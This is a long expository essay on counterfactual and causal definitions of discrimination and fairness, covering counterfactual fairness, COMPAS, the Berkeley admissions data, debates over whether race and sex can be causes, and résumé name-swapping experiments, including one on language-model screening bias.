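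The trouble is that we keep the fact about screening without cutting it off from its causes, so we can reason backwards from it to Joan's age. In the Ramsey-test version, keeping a fact means replacing its equation, so we can't make this inference.

Beckers considers two repairs. The first is to require that the model leave open whether the cause and effect go together. This would not block the inference about Joan's age, because the model that keeps only the fact about age screening already leaves open whether being a woman and being over 50 go together. It would also exclude the most ordinary causes, because if an effect happens exactly when its cause does, no model leaves open whether they go together. The second repair is to drop, before we intervene, every kept fact that depends on the supposed cause. That would include the fact about age screening, so Joan's sex would no longer count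 as a cause of her rejection.

Beckers concludes that the difference-making version can't be repaired, which seems right for the definition as it stands. The Ramsey-test version survives this objection, though Beckers notes that it can't distinguish cases like the two committees from cases like the two-stage firm. Both versions also have a smaller fault. If the equations guarantee that something happens, we can't suspend judgement about it, so it may not count as a cause even of things that would not have happened without it. Beckers shows that removing the supposed cause's equation at the start fixes this fault in the difference-making version.

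### Is the factual version really factual?

*Factual Difference-Making* (Günther 2024) presents the latest of these versions as an alternative to counterfactual theories. We leave open whether the cause occurred, then suppose that it did and see whether the effect follows. We never suppose that the cause was absent. Andreas and Günther suggest that perhaps we should stop thinking of causes as counterfactual difference-makers.

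Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, proves that a partly counterfactual procedure picks out exactly the same causes:

1. Imagine a complete situation in which neither the cause nor the effect happens. It should obey the same equations and share as many facts as possible with the actual situation.
2. Keep the facts that the two situations share, and leave the others open.
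3. Put the cause back, and see whether the effect must follow.

If Joan is not a woman and the employer does not reject her, she must be 50 or under. So we imagine, say, a man of 40, who differs from Joan on all three facts in the model. If we then make this applicant a woman and leave her age unspecified, the employer must reject her.

Ackermans also gives a fully counterfactual version, in which the applicant stays 40 when we change the sex. Everything that counts as a cause in the factual version also counts as one in this version, and the two give the same results in all the cases that Andreas and Günther discuss. Ackermans found differences only when an equation has at least three inputs and combines "and" with "or" in a complicated way.

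The dispute over the but-for test is therefore about where the counterfactual should start, not whether to use one. We can support "the employer rejected Joan because she is a woman" with a counterfactual that starts from a man of 40 and changes his sex. The but-for test instead starts from Joan, who is 55, and changes her sex, which gives a man of 55.

Ackermans has two further doubts about giving up counterfactuals. One is that the success of the factual version doesn't tell us what causation is, because we can interpret its equations either as regularities or as counterfactuals. The other is that it is hard to imagine events that neither happen nor fail to happen. The second seems weaker, since suspending judgement only means having no opinion about whether something happened, as jurors often have to do. Andreas and Günther object that counterfactual theories often rely on combinations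 of events that the causal laws rule out. But that is no reason to prefer their version to Ackermans's partly counterfactual one, since its imagined situation obeys the same equations as theirs.

The factual version is also awkward for discrimination cases because of a condition on which facts we can give up when we leave the cause and effect open. Any such fact that is neither upstream nor downstream of the cause must be more "deviant", or out of the ordinary, than its opposite. This is reasonable for rocks, since throwing one is more out of the ordinary than not throwing one. But to show that the employer rejected Joan because of her age, we have to give up the fact that she is a woman. Her age is then a cause only if being a woman is more deviant than not being one. If deviance depends on who usually applies, her age could be a cause when most applicants are men but not when most are women,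 even though the employer applied the same rule to her in both cases. Ackermans's two versions keep this condition, so they have the same problem.

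## What does a causal model say would have happened had someone's race or sex been different?

Joan's employer had a rule that mentioned her sex, so we could change her sex and apply the rule again. Many organisations never look at an applicant's race or sex, but look at test scores, grades and other facts that may depend on them. If we suppose that Nora had not been Latina, we have to decide whether her test score would have been different too. We can calculate an answer with an equation for the score, but different equations give different answers, and we often can't tell from data which equation is right.

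### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, applied the rule for interventions to computer programs that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. On their definition, a prediction about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. More exactly, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

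P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all values of x, a, a′ and y. The terms are as follows:

- A is the protected attribute (no longer the antecedent of a conditional). The person's actual value is a, and a′ is some other value.
- X is everything else we observe about the person, such as test scores, and x is its actual value.
- U is the set of exogenous variables, which we don't observe.
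- Ŷ is the prediction, and y is a value it could take.
- Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction after an intervention that sets A to a′.
- The part after the bar is what we know about the actual person, which we use to work out how probable each value of U is.

Both sides use the same facts about the same person and differ only in the intervention. We calculate each side with Pearl's three-step procedure, as we did for Tom.

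The definition lets X change with race. If race affects test scores, the intervention on race changes the person's score as well. People often describe the definition as if it held everything else fixed. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) states the formula correctly but explains it as changing someone's race while all other observed variables stay the same. A predictor can meet that requirement without meeting the definition, and vice versa.

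Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too but are no more aggressive than anybody else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. If it uses both race and colour, it can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race and so estimate how aggressive each driver is. In this example, the insurer needs to know people's race to make a counterfactually fair prediction.

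### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It recorded each student's race, sex, entrance exam score, earlier grade average and first-year law school grades. They wanted to predict the first-year grades. A predictor is always counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attributes don't affect, but Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected all of the recorded scores and grades. They therefore built two predictors from variables the survey had not recorded.

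The first method assumes that each student has a level of knowledge that is independent of race and sex and helps determine all three marks. It estimates this level and bases the prediction on it alone. The second method first predicts the exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, then uses only the differences between a student's actual marks and the predicted ones.

| What the predictor uses | Prediction error (root mean square) |
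|---|---|
| Exam score, earlier grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Exam score and earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Leftovers | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fairness cost some accuracy, though not much: the largest error is about 6 per cent above the smallest.

Kusner and colleagues tested whether the first two predictors were unfair by assuming that the model with the knowledge variable was true, generating students from it, and changing their race or sex. Changing race changed the predictions, but less for the predictor that ignored race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because sex hardly affected the exam score or earlier grades in the fitted model.

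These results show how the predictors behave if the model is right. Kusner and colleagues admitted that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and called such models provisional.

### Three answers about Nora

Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 70 on a test and looks at nothing else. Let A be 1 for a Latina applicant and 0 for anyone else, let S be the score, and let U stand for everything else that affects it. The model is

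S = U − 8A.

Being Latina therefore lowers an applicant's score by eight points, perhaps because of how teachers have treated her. Nora has A = 1 and S = 65, so the college turned her down. What would have happened if she had not been Latina?

1. From 65 = U − 8, we get U = 73.
2. We set A to 0.
3. The equation now gives S = 73, which is above 70.

So it is true that she would have been admitted. By Kusner and colleagues' definition, the college's rule is unfair, even though the college never looks at anyone's ethnicity. The college could make the rule fair by adding eight points to every Latina applicant's score, so that it admits exactly those applicants with U of at least 70.

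The college might answer that it would have turned down anyone who scored 65. To check this, we set A to 0 and hold S at 65. Nora's score is still below 70, so on this evaluation it is false that she would have been admitted.

Someone else might deny that being Latina affects scores. Their model has no arrow from A to S, and the equation is S = U. Then U is 65, so setting A to 0 leaves S at 65, and the sentence is false again.

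| Equation | What we set | Her score | Would she have been admitted? | Choice behind the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = U − 8A | A = 0 | 73 | Yes | Count the effect of ethnicity on the score |
| S = U − 8A | A = 0 and S = 65 | 65 | No | Count only how the college treats a given score |
| S = U | A = 0 | 65 | No | Deny that ethnicity affects the score |

Nora and the college can agree on every equation and still give different answers, because they are evaluating different counterfactuals. The college is evaluating "if Nora had not been Latina and had still scored 65, she would have been admitted". The standard rule does not allow us to hold the score fixed when the antecedent is only "if Nora had not been Latina". The person who removes the arrow, by contrast, disagrees with Nora about what causes test scores. An eight-point gap between the groups' average scores would not settle that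 disagreement, since the gap could have another cause.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

An attribute can be linked to a decision in three ways. It has a direct effect if the decision depends on the attribute itself, and an indirect effect if it changes something else the decision depends on, such as a test score. A link is spurious if something else affects both the attribute and the decision, or is otherwise associated with both.

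Let Y be 1 if the college admits the applicant, and let W₀ and W₁ be the scores she would have if A were 0 and 1. With a as the applicant's actual group, Rho and colleagues' definitions then become:

- Direct effect: P(Y_{A←1, W←W₀} = 1 | A = a) − P(Y_{A←0} = 1 | A = a). We change her ethnicity but leave her with the score she would have had at A = 0.
- Indirect effect: P(Y_{A←0, W←W₁} = 1 | A = a) − P(Y_{A←0} = 1 | A = a). We change only her score, to what it would have been at A = 1.
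- Spurious effect: P(Y_{A←0} = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y_{A←0} = 1 | A = 0). We set A to 0 for everybody and see what difference between the groups remains.

For example, suppose that a panel takes two points off Latina applicants' scores, that being Latina lowers the score itself by eight points, and that U is on average three points lower among Latina applicants because more of them live in a town with poor schools. Latina applicants then end up 13 points behind on average, of which two points are direct, eight indirect and three spurious.

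The spurious part makes no difference to what would have happened to Nora, because an intervention on her ethnicity doesn't move her to another town. Rho and colleagues overlook this when they apply their definitions to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the causal graph they inferred, race has no direct or indirect effect on the COMPAS score, so the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race. They also found a spurious effect of 23 to 28 percentage points on the probability of a high score. They describe this as how much more likely a high score would have been if an individual had been African-American. But their formula compares two groups of people after the same intervention, so the result is not a counterfactual about any one defendant, though it may be a good reason to object to COMPAS, as they argue.

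Whether an institution looks fair can depend on which effects we count. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44.2 per cent of male graduate applicants and 34.6 per cent of female ones. Peter Bickel and colleagues found no significant difference within departments. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows that if no hidden factor affects more than one of these variables, the main definition of counterfactual fairness requires equal overall rates, which Berkeley didn't have.

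Kusner and colleagues gave a second definition for such cases, which holds a variable at its actual value if we consider the attribute's influence on it acceptable. They thought this was right for the choice of department, because they saw that choice as under the applicant's control. Someone who believes that women avoided certain departments because of how those departments treated them could reasonably disagree.

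If one department favours men and another favours women, the average direct effect of sex may be zero even though both departments discriminate.

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, along similar lines. *Mind the Gap* (2024) interprets the ban on disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects. It also describes disparate impact, under which an employer may rely on a variable linked to a protected attribute if the business needs it. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns this into a requirement that the attribute have no effect through any pathway that lacks such a justification. The two requirements can conflict. For instance, if Nora's college adds eight points for Latina applicants, it removes the total effect of ethnicity on admission by introducing a direct effect.

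Direct and indirect effects can also cancel out. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which belonging to one gender lowers a worker's performance enough to reduce their pay by one unit, but the employer pays that gender one unit extra. Changing a worker's gender then leaves their pay the same, so pay seems to be counterfactually fair even though the employer sets it partly by gender.

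Ricardo Silva, who helped develop counterfactual fairness (and is not the Silva who defends the material reading of counterfactuals), replied to this example in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He says that the definition of counterfactual fairness was meant for choosing what information a new predictor may use, not for diagnosing decisions that people already make. If so, it isn't the right test for a complaint like Nora's, even though we evaluate her counterfactual by the same rule.

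Silva takes another objection more seriously. Whatever lowered Nora's score by eight points may keep holding her back at college, so admitting her on the basis of U may not help her. Silva answers that institutions should share the burden if she struggles, for instance by making it easy to transfer to another course.

### Can data settle which graph is right?

Data can sometimes rule out an arrow, but usually only with the help of assumptions. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, resample a dataset many times, use a search program to find the causal graphs that fit each sample, and evaluate the counterfactuals in all of them. In one test, they generated data on 1,000 imaginary people with a protected attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂. They trained a simple classifier on X₁ and X₂ and calculated how many of the people it rejected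 would have been accepted if A had been 1 instead of 0.

| Assumption about the graph | Average share who would have been accepted | Range covering 95% of graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60% |
| X₁ and X₂ do not affect A | 57.9% | 50 to 66.7% |
| A does not affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

The data and the classifier are the same in every row. Someone who assumes only that X₁ and X₂ do not affect A will find strong evidence of discrimination, while someone who rules out an effect of A on X₁ will find almost none.

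Valério and colleagues used the court records behind the COMPAS studies to train their own classifiers, which were not given the defendants' race. When they changed white defendants to black ones, each classifier reversed between 27 and 42 per cent of its predictions that a defendant would not reoffend. The classifiers could only have responded to effects of race on other variables, such as previous convictions. In Rho and colleagues' graph, race has no effect on the score, even through previous convictions.

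The two studies examine different predictions, but they probably disagree mainly because Valério and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, if race and convictions are associated, and convictions can't affect race, then race must affect convictions, directly or through something else in the data. Rho and colleagues allow for hidden common causes, so for them the association can be spurious. Neither team can tell from the court records alone whether there are hidden common causes.

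In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) thinks we should stop looking for a single correct model of systems that involve people. Álvarez simulates two credit officers whose causal models of the same loan applicants differ by one arrow. The gap in approval rates between two groups is 59 percentage points for one officer and 17 for the other, and the officers disagree about 21.7 per cent of the applicants. This shows that the choice of model matters, but one of the models could still be correct. Whether teachers' treatment of Latina pupils lowered their scores is a factual question, even if we have no good way of answering it.

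Hidden common causes also make it hard to establish whether Berkeley discriminated within departments. The statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel that something unrecorded might affect both which department people apply to and whether they get in. For instance, if only very well-prepared women apply to a certain department, it could admit men and women at equal rates and still discriminate against women.

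Bhadane and colleagues adapt a test by Pearl that allows for this, as long as nothing hidden also affects sex. Suppose sex has no direct effect on admission to the physics department. Each applicant to the university is then either someone the department would admit or someone it would reject, whatever their sex. The percentage of men who apply to physics and get in can't be higher than the percentage of applicants the department would admit. Likewise, the percentage of women who apply to physics and are rejected can't be higher than the percentage it would reject. So if the men's and women's figures add up to more than 100 per cent, sex does have a direct effect on admission.

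But the sum can't exceed 100 per cent if fewer than half of the men and fewer than half of the women apply to physics. Berkeley had 101 departments, so this was probably true of all of them. If so, the test could not have detected discrimination there, however unfairly the departments behaved.

### Can data settle what Nora would have scored?

Even if being Latina lowers scores by eight points on average, it does not follow that Nora herself would have scored 73. The equation S = U − 8A includes the further assumption that the same U determines an applicant's score whether or not she is Latina. Silva compares such equations with ones in which U may change when A does, and notes that no experiment can distinguish them.

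Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and that the average is 60 for Latina applicants and 68 for everybody else. Let ρ be the correlation between the score a person would get as a Latina applicant and the score the same person would get otherwise. If nothing else affects both ethnicity and scores, then, given Nora's 65, her score had she not been Latina is normally distributed with

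mean 68 + 5ρ and standard deviation 10√(1 − ρ²).

| ρ | Expected score | Probability of at least 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 72.5 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 70.5 | 52% |
| 0 | 68 | 42% |

The equation S = U − 8A corresponds to the first row. We can't measure ρ because nobody takes the test both as a Latina applicant and as someone who isn't Latina. The table of student types in Tom's case has the same problem.

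Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, settle the matter by assuming that each outcome depends on a single exogenous number and always rises with it. A person's rank within their group then stays the same after the intervention. Nora did better than about 69 per cent of Latina applicants, so had she not been Latina, she would have done better than about 69 per cent of non-Latina applicants and scored 73. We can estimate ranks from data, and the method still works if being Latina lowers some applicants' scores more than others'. But it works only because the assumption rules out every row of the table except the first.

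Another response is to report a range. Rho and colleagues sample many models that fit the data and report the interval containing 95 per cent of the results. For the indirect effect of being male on the chance of a high COMPAS score, the interval runs from −5.8 to +17.4 percentage points, so we can't even tell whether the effect is positive. For Nora, the range is as wide as possible if we assume nothing about ρ. At ρ = −1, she would have scored 63 and certainly been turned down.

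Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, change the definition instead. They separate a student's ability from passing disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour. Their counterfactual keeps the ability but draws the disturbances afresh. They assume we can work out a student's ability from what we observe.

Suppose Nora's coursework shows that her ability is 70, and good luck on the day of the test added three points, giving the same U of 73 as before. If we keep her luck fixed, she would have scored 73 had she not been Latina. If we draw her luck again, with good and bad luck equally likely, she would have had only a 50 per cent chance of reaching 70.

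Generali Lince and colleagues think it natural to redraw the disturbances, and it may be when we are designing a predictor for future students. It is less natural when we ask what would have happened to Nora on that day. Redrawing them is like tossing the coin again in Morgenbesser's bet, where "you would have won" sounds right because we keep the actual toss. The new definition also redraws Nora's luck when we leave her ethnicity unchanged, so "if Nora had been Latina, she would have scored 65" is no longer certain, although she is Latina and did score 65.

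### Is counterfactual fairness just equal rates?

A predictor satisfies demographic parity if its predictions have the same distribution in every group, as when a college admits the same percentage of Latina applicants as of other applicants. We can check this without a causal model. If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, most of the difficulties about graphs and exogenous variables would not matter.

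Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that it does. They gave a proof in each direction:

- From counterfactual fairness to parity: changing A makes no difference to a fair prediction, so the prediction depends only on U. If U is independent of A, it has the same distribution in every group, and so does the prediction.
- From parity to counterfactual fairness: take any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its output as the exogenous variable U. This U is independent of A, and a prediction based on it doesn't change when we intervene on A.

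Silva accepts the first proof only when the prediction depends solely on exogenous variables independent of A. Suppose instead that a college admits applicants from one town and rejects those from another, and more Latina applicants live in the second town, though not because they are Latina. Changing an applicant's ethnicity would not change her town, so the rule is counterfactually fair. But it admits a smaller percentage of Latina applicants than of others, so it violates parity.

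According to Silva, the second proof has a worse problem, which is that calling a predictor's output U doesn't make it a real cause of anyone's test score. Suppose Nora's college now admits non-Latina applicants with at least 70 and Latina applicants with at least 62. Both cutoffs are a fifth of a standard deviation above the group's average, so the college admits 42 per cent of each group and satisfies parity. It admits Nora, who scored 65. Had she not been Latina, she would have needed 70. By the table above, her chance of reaching it could be anything from 42 to 100 per cent, or less than 42 if ρ is negative, so the rule is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1.

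Rosenblatt and Witter knew that a predictor with demographic parity can fail to be counterfactually fair if someone else has already specified the causal model. Their result is for people who may choose the model themselves. It is a useful warning, because an organisation with equal admission rates can always invent a model in which its decisions are counterfactually fair. But it does not show that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent in general, and Silva is right to reject that claim. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites the equivalence as an established result.

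Generali Lince and colleagues have since proved a more limited connection, that a predictor is counterfactually fair on their definition if and only if it satisfies parity among people of the same ability. This is stricter than overall parity. A college could satisfy overall parity by admitting 42 per cent of each group, taking the most able non-Latina applicants but choosing Latina applicants by lottery. An able Latina applicant would then have a much lower chance of admission than an equally able non-Latina applicant.

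## Can such a claim be true if the person's race or sex could not have been different?

We worked out what Nora would have scored had she not been Latina by changing a 1 to a 0 and solving an equation. It is less clear what that change would correspond to in Nora's life. Some statisticians think such counterfactuals make no sense, because even an ideal experiment could not change an applicant's ethnicity. Some philosophers worry instead that there may be no possible world in which Nora exists and is not Latina.

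The fact that nobody can change something does not show that it could not have been different. Nobody could have stopped Vesuvius erupting in AD 79, but it could have stayed quiet, and it makes sense to say that many people in Pompeii would then have lived longer.

### No causation without manipulation

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, took the view that only something that could be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause. Let t be a treatment and c the alternative to it. If Y_t(u) is the result for a person u who gets t, and Y_c(u) is the result for the same person with c, the effect of t on u is

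Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

We can observe only one of the two results, but both have to make sense for the same person. The experiment may be unethical or impractical, as long as it is possible in principle. Holland thought that a student's schooling meets this condition but that race and sex do not.

Holland compared three explanations of why a woman did well in an exam. He counted "because her teacher coached her" as a causal claim, since it means that she would have done worse without the coaching. He was unsure about "because she studied", since it is hard to see how an experimenter could make somebody study. He took "because she is a woman" to mean only that women do better than men in the exam. Holland and Donald Rubin summed up this view as "no causation without manipulation". If they are right, "the college turned Nora down because she is Latina" can mean only that the college turns down a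 larger share of Latina applicants than of others.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Race is a necessary property of the people who have it.
2. So a person of one race could not have been of another.
3. So no counterfactual that begins "if this person had been of another race" is true, except trivially.
4. So the effect of race on a person is undefined.
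5. Every cause has a defined effect on the people it acts on.
6. So race is not a cause.

Marcellesi rejects the fifth line because the same standard led Holland to deny that children's primary school results can affect which secondary school they choose. The results obviously can, if only because schools consider them when deciding whom to admit, so Holland's framework must leave out some real causes.

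Marcellesi rejects the first line of argument because Holland supports it only by claiming that race could not be a treatment in an experiment. The case of Vesuvius shows that what could have happened doesn't depend on what an experimenter could bring about. Marcellesi instead suggests the motto "no causation without counterfactual states".

Marcellesi also thinks that an experiment on race may be possible in principle. If a person's race depends on their biology and environment, scientists could alter embryos' genes at random thirty days after conception and swap the embryos between mothers. This would be monstrous, but it would not break any law of nature. He admits that the experiment would fail if race depends on ancestry, because the embryos would still have the same biological parents. That is a serious gap in Nora's case, since most people think that being Latina depends at least partly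 on where one's family comes from.

The experiment would also answer the wrong question. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, points out that someone who was turned down for a job last week is not asking whether she would have got it if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race. She might never have applied for the job in that life.

Other critics defend race and sex as causes more directly, as Clark and Madelyn Glymour did in their 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* compares these attributes with other things that nobody can control. Moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes, and we know what it would be for there to be no earthquake. Similarly, someone born with two X chromosomes could have been born with an X and a Y. What people can control also changes over time. For example,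 people once had no way to alter blood cholesterol.

Judea Pearl calls a variable a cause if other variables respond to it. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he counts sex as a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it. The paper is mainly a reply to Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman, who argue that the effect of obesity on lifespan is undefined because losing weight through diet may affect health differently from losing it through exercise. Pearl answers that the effect of obesity itself is the effect of the smallest change that would make someone obese and leave everything else alone. We can change the pressure in a tyre only by changing its temperature, its volume or the amount of air in it, but we still say the pressure affects how bumpy the ride is.

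Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, adds that such effects are useful to know. If cholesterol had no effect on lifespan, we could conclude that diets that work only by lowering cholesterol won't lengthen anybody's life. This argument is convincing for cholesterol but less so for ethnicity, because no policy works by changing whether applicants are Latina.

The trouble with ethnicity may be that we could change too many things, rather than none. In *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), James Woodward considers the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring. We could imagine changing an applicant's sex, an employer's belief about her sex, or the laws and customs that let employers favour men. Holland thought people should mean the last of these. Woodward sees no reason to allow only one reading,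 but agrees that the three changes would probably have different results and so belong to different causal claims.

### If the committee had thought otherwise

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that studies of discrimination should be about perceived race, not race itself. Nora's sentence then becomes "if the committee had thought that Nora was not Latina, it would have admitted her". This deals with both worries, because we can change what a committee believes, and the committee could have been wrong about Nora even if she could not have been anything but Latina. Changing that belief leaves her earlier life as it was, so her test score is still 65.

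Marcellesi finds it ad hoc to replace race with perceived race, and asks why we shouldn't also replace work experience with perceived work experience. This is a weak objection, because employers do respond to what they think an applicant has done, which is why some people lie on their CVs.

Marcellesi has a better objection, about where the perceptions come from. If race is not a cause, a woman's race can't cause an employer to perceive her as belonging to it. Suppose the employer goes by skin colour, which doesn't match race perfectly. The employer will then treat some people outside the group badly and miss some people inside it. Marcellesi would call this discrimination by colour, not by race. We seem to need race as a cause of what employers perceive to explain why it is racial discrimination when they do pick out the members of a race.

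The philosopher Bernstein, in *Social Dependence*, argues that some effects don't depend on how other people perceive a person. In one of her examples, Cane, who is non-binary, is struggling in private to decide what sort of tie to wear. It may be true that Cane wouldn't have struggled had they not been non-binary, but the struggle doesn't depend on how Cane's friends see them. In another example, Sunita, a Dalit woman in India, is sad that her caste limits whom she can marry. Other people perceive her as Dalit, but they do so because she is Dalit and was born into the group, so their perception is not the best explanation of her situation.

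Bernstein also argues that socially constructed things can be causes, in reply to people who appeal to perceptions of race or sex because they think otherwise. Money, for example, is socially constructed, and spending it gets people goods.

Her examples show that perceived race can't replace race in every case. If being Latina lowered Nora's score by eight points, it did so before the committee had heard of her, so the committee's perception can't explain it. Weinberger makes the same point about job qualifications. We could appeal instead to the perceptions of every teacher Nora ever had, but that would be close to describing what it is to grow up Latina. If Nora complains only about how the committee read her application, though, its perception of her race is probably the right thing to change in the counterfactual.

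### Signals of race

Weinberger thinks that a good experiment can measure an effect of race without changing anyone's race and without going into anyone's mind. If we want to know whether a firm discriminates, we don't need to know how many people sat on its hiring committee or when each of them noticed an applicant's race. It is enough to change a signal of race, such as the name on a job application. Let A be the applicant's race, N the name and Y whether the employer calls back. The argument goes as follows:

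1. Outside the experiment, names track race, so we can say roughly what sort of name the applicant would have had if A had been different.
2. The experimenter puts a name of that sort on the application, but leaves the applicant's race and qualifications as they are.
3. If A affects Y only through N, the new name has the same effect on Y as a change in A would have had. If A also affects Y in another way, such as through qualifications, the new name gives us only the part of the effect that goes through N.
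4. So if the employer responds differently to the new name, the applicant's race makes a difference to how the employer treats her.

An ordinary intervention on N would cut the link between the applicant's race and the name. But an employer could learn nothing about race from a name that had no connection to it. The experiment works because the experimenter chooses names that imitate a change in A, and because the employer, who doesn't know about the experiment, still treats them as signals of race.

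Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Genuine paintings cost more than forgeries that look almost the same only because people care about authenticity. Nobody can turn a forgery into a genuine painting to see how the price changes, but we could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. This doesn't make being authentic the same as being listed as authentic, since buyers care whether the painting is genuine and know that the catalogue may be wrong.

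An experiment can also block a signal. In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that police can't see a driver's race in the dark, so a larger racial disparity during the day would be evidence that officers take race into account.

Step 1 will not satisfy someone who thinks that counterfactuals about race make no sense, because it relies on one about what this applicant's name would have been if she had been white. Weinberger accepts that he has so far replaced the question of whether race causes callbacks with the question of whether it causes its signals. But the experiment doesn't need step 1. The employer only has to treat the name as evidence of race, and we can check how good that evidence is by looking at who has which names, without knowing what Nora's parents would have called her if her race had been different. However, we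 then measure the effect of what the employer infers about race, which is closer to Greiner and Rubin's approach.

Signals are also hard to separate when people meet in person. After the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, academics commissioned a play in which actors of the opposite sex copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. But people judge a smile differently in a man and in a woman. To test the effect of Clinton's sex, we might have to change the smile too, and then it is hard to know what else to change. Weinberger thinks there may be no meaningful way to settle what effect her sex had in this case.

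### What happens when experimenters swap the names?

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to nearly 5,000 made-up résumés and sent them to employers in Boston and Chicago. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks, and that a better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more than it helped those with Black-sounding names. The callback rates were about 9.7 per cent for white-sounding names and 6.5 per cent for Black-sounding names.

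Because the names were assigned at random, these figures support a counterfactual about the whole batch. If the employers had received the résumés with Black names under white names instead, they would have called back about 50 per cent more of them. We can infer much less from the figures about any one résumé. About 93.5 per cent of the résumés with Black names got no callback, and most of those would have got none under a white name either. The share of all résumés that would have succeeded only under a white name is at least 3.2 per cent (the gap between the two callback rates) and at most 9.7 per cent (the callback rate for white names). So if we pick one of the rejected résumés with Black names at random, the probability that a white name would have changed the result is between about 3 and 10 per cent.

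A much larger experiment lets us say something about particular firms. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 made-up applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was not significant, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Because each firm received many applications, the counterfactual can be about the firm: if it had received the same applications with white names, it would have contacted more of the applicants.

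Experimenters have since run similar tests on language models, which some employers use to screen applicants. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked several models whether to interview candidates, and varied the race and sex that the applications suggested. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. When the prompt also contained realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

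We can normally observe only one of Holland's two results, but a program also lets us observe both. We can give it an application, return it to its starting state, and give it the same application with another name. If its answers don't vary by chance, we learn directly whether it would have rejected this applicant under the other name. We can't do this with an employer, because we can't return a person to the state they were in before reading the application.

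In all three experiments, the antecedent is about what an application contains. For Nora, it would be "if her application had carried a name that suggested she was not Latina". Suppose again that her college admits everyone who scores at least 70 and looks at nothing else. The college would have rejected her under any name, so a name-swapping experiment would find no discrimination there, even if being Latina had lowered her score by the eight points she needed. Most of the applicants in these experiments are also fictitious. The experiments show how employers treat applications, but there is usually no real person whom "if this applicant had been white from birth" could describe.

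### Could Nora not have been Latina?

Suppose Nora does mean to ask about herself and not about her application. Origin essentialists hold that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm. If they are right, and being Latina depends on ancestry, Nora could not have belonged to another group, at least as people now draw the groups. She might have had the same ancestors in a society that had no category "Latina", but she wants to know how she would have fared in this society as a member of another group.

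On Lewis's theory, a counterfactual is true if its antecedent is true at no accessible world. So if Nora could not have been anything other than Latina, "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" and "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have been turned down" are both true. Lewis thought no one can say what an impossible situation would be like, so he was content to count all such sentences as true.

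Bernstein disagrees. She calls conditionals that run contrary to social facts "countersocials", and compares two of them about a Black woman:

- Had she not been Black, the police would not have stopped her car.
- Had she not been Black, the tulips by a certain road would have flowered sooner.

The first seems true and the second false. If being Black is essential to this woman, both have impossible antecedents, so not every conditional with an impossible antecedent can be true. Scientists use such conditionals too. In an example Bernstein takes from Tan, diamond is necessarily covalently bonded, but we can partly explain why it conducts electricity badly by saying that it would have been a better conductor had it not been covalently bonded.

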